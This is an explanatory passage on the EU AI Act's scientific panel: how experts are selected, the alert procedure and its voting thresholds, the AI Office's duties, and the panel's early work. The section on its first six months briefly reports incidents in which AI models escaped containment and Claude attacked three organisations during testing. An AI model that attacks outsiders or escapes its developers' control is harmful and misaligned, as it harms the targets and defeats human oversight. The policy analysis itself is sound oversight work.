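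Experts apply to the panel through an open call, and the Commission selects members without nominations from governments. A national authority can provide a written statement vouching for a candidate's expertise, but only as a supporting document. Members serve in a personal capacity, whereas the EU's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report was an official.

Governments influenced the selection rules because the Commission needed member states' approval for the regulation. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that governments used this requirement to press for national quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose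 the best candidates, wherever they came from.

The call ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and drew hundreds of applicants. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their nationalities, according to the European Commission's list, are as follows:

| Nationality | Experts |
|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 3 each |
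| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 2 each |
| The other 14 EU member states | 1 each |
| Iceland, Norway | 1 each |
| Canada, UK, United States | 2 each |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 1 each |

Of the 30 countries, only Liechtenstein has no expert on the panel. The Commission gave 11 of the 12 places open to other nationalities to people from outside the 30, so it seems to have shared Zenner's wish for foreign expertise. One of the two Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, so the overlap between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel extends to the EU's panel.

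During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest, while the UN panel's July report did not list its members' employers.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than it is of governments and companies. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair, but the Commission formally appoints both and assigns experts to tasks. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. If the experts thought the AI Office was too lenient with a company, they would have to tell the AI Office itself, which also organises their work.

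### How the panel issues a qualified alert

The formal warning is called a qualified alert. The grounds and required contents are in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the official text of that part of the Act, and the implementing regulation adds the voting rule. An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do without a request from the Commission.
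2. They set out why they suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk.
3. They describe the facts and their reasons, and give a point of contact at the company that provides the model.
4. A majority of the panel's members approve the alert.
5. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel, and can later correct or withdraw it.

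Having reason to suspect a risk is a fairly low standard, since the experts do not have to prove that the model has harmed anyone, but the risk has to be concrete. The panel could probably issue an alert if tests showed that a newly released model could guide a novice through an attack on hospital computers, but a paper arguing that some future model might do so would not be enough.

The second ground, systemic risk, depends partly on how much computation was used to train the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also include a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. An alert on this ground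 could therefore concern a company that has not reported how much computing power it used.

An alert needs votes from 31 of the panel's 60 members. The rule requires a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The Oxford proposal for a UN panel left this point open. The EU panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, which counts members who do not reply as agreeing and could make a majority easier to reach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, had recommended a simple majority in its comments on the draft regulation. It pointed out that European experts could still decide the outcome even if the panel included more people from elsewhere.

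The panel needs less support to gather evidence than to issue an alert:

| Action | Support needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with companies or other groups | Three members | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask the Commission to demand a company's documents | One third of members (20 of 60) | The AI Office, within two weeks |
| Issue a qualified alert | A majority of members (31 of 60) | The panel |

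Only the expert in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, and two contributors may see documents that the Commission obtains for the panel. This protects trade secrets but could make it difficult to vote on an alert. If the three experts found something alarming in a company's test results, the other 57 would apparently have to vote without reading those results.

The pay rules could also discourage alerts. Under the regulation, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently do so unpaid, alongside their normal jobs.

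### What the AI Office must do and what it may do

The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin when that information arrives. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law with its explanatory recitals, lists several measures that can follow if the AI Office acts on a warning. These include requests for information, evaluations of the model and demands that the company reduce the risk. The strongest measures are to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, after which the company must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

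An alert has less legal effect than this list suggests, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to. According to one recital, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot make those follow-ups mandatory. The AI Office can also demand information from a company without an alert. In practice, an alert adds a deadline and a record that most of the panel saw a reason to worry. An official who closed an alert would have a lot to explain if the model later caused serious harm.

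That pressure would be stronger if outsiders knew about the alert. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation does not mention publishing alerts. The AI Office could therefore dismiss an alert without member states or the public hearing about it.

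### The AI Board and help for national authorities

Member states' officials sit on the AI Board, which is separate from the scientific panel. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates how countries apply the Act. Its members speak for their governments, whereas members of the scientific panel may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Irish Presidency of the EU Council chaired the meeting on 18 November.

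The Board has little control over the panel. The Commission consults the Board on how many experts to appoint, and the AI Office regularly tells it about the panel's requests for company documents. The AI Office must also inform the Board before acting on an alert. But the Board cannot block an alert or edit an opinion, so a government that disagrees with the experts has to argue with the Commission about what to do next.

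Governments can also make use of the panel. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Suppose Malta's authority is examining an AI system and has nobody who can test it properly:

1. The authority sends a request to the AI Office that explains what help it needs and why.
2. The AI Office checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It also considers how busy the panel is and whether other countries would still have access to the experts.
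3. It decides within two weeks and has to give reasons if it refuses.
4. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to help.

Small states probably have the most to gain from this, because they are the least likely to employ such specialists. However, under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, member states may have to pay fees at the same rate as the Commission.

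The same amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it, but may wait up to four months to learn whether the office will do so. A majority of the panel's experts can get a decision much faster, though the panel's alerts concern models rather than whole systems.

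### The panel's first six months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, two months after the Commission appointed the panel. The panel has more members than the office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf.

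On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. These included the OpenAI incident and one at Anthropic, whose model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to explain every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

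The panel had issued no publicly known alert or opinion by early December 2026. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding which subjects to prioritise. Those under discussion included cyber risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The UN panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident in September. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's experts were slower to contribute, but their questions may bring out facts that the companies had not volunteered. The public may never see the full answers, because much of their content could be confidential.

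### Evidence that may end up in court

Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Companies therefore have good reason to contest the evidence and the procedure, whereas a government can ignore a paragraph it dislikes in the International AI Safety Report.

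The two incidents show how such a dispute might arise. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers were already arguing over whether the Act applied when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the case in October. According to Stanciuc, the argument for applying the Act is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The panel can explain what the agents did and how the companies could have contained them, but it cannot settle what "research" means in the Act.

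A company probably could not sue over an alert itself, since the alert imposes nothing on it. It could challenge a later decision to restrict its model, and its lawyers would then examine the alert that started the case. They might ask whether anyone else could repeat the test, or whether an expert who voted had failed to declare an interest. An alert has to identify the model, the safeguard and the test, while a sentence such as "some evidence suggests that safeguards are weak" may be adequate in a report for ministers.

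This may make the experts more careful, but it may also make them wait too long to issue an alert. The Commission can reduce the problem by using an alert only to open a case and then collecting its own evidence. A plausible suspicion is enough reason to ask a company for documents, while a recall would need much stronger proof.

The ban on ties to AI providers makes the panel's evidence easier to defend, but it excludes the people who know most about how companies train and monitor their models. Zenner notes that many of the best researchers have industry ties, such as a grant or a contract to test a model for weaknesses. He thinks this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. That would be reasonable for a body that only gives advice, but it is riskier when the panel issues an alert, because a company's lawyers need only one member with industry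 ties to cast doubt on a narrow vote.

The panel can recover some of the missing knowledge. The ban covers only the term of office, so former employees can join. The panel can also question current employees at hearings. Companies have seats on the Advisory Forum, a third body under the Act, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one of the forum's two new co-chairs works for a Portuguese AI analytics company. But neither a hearing nor the forum gives the experts a colleague who has recently run a safety test inside a leading developer and can tell them which documents to ask for.
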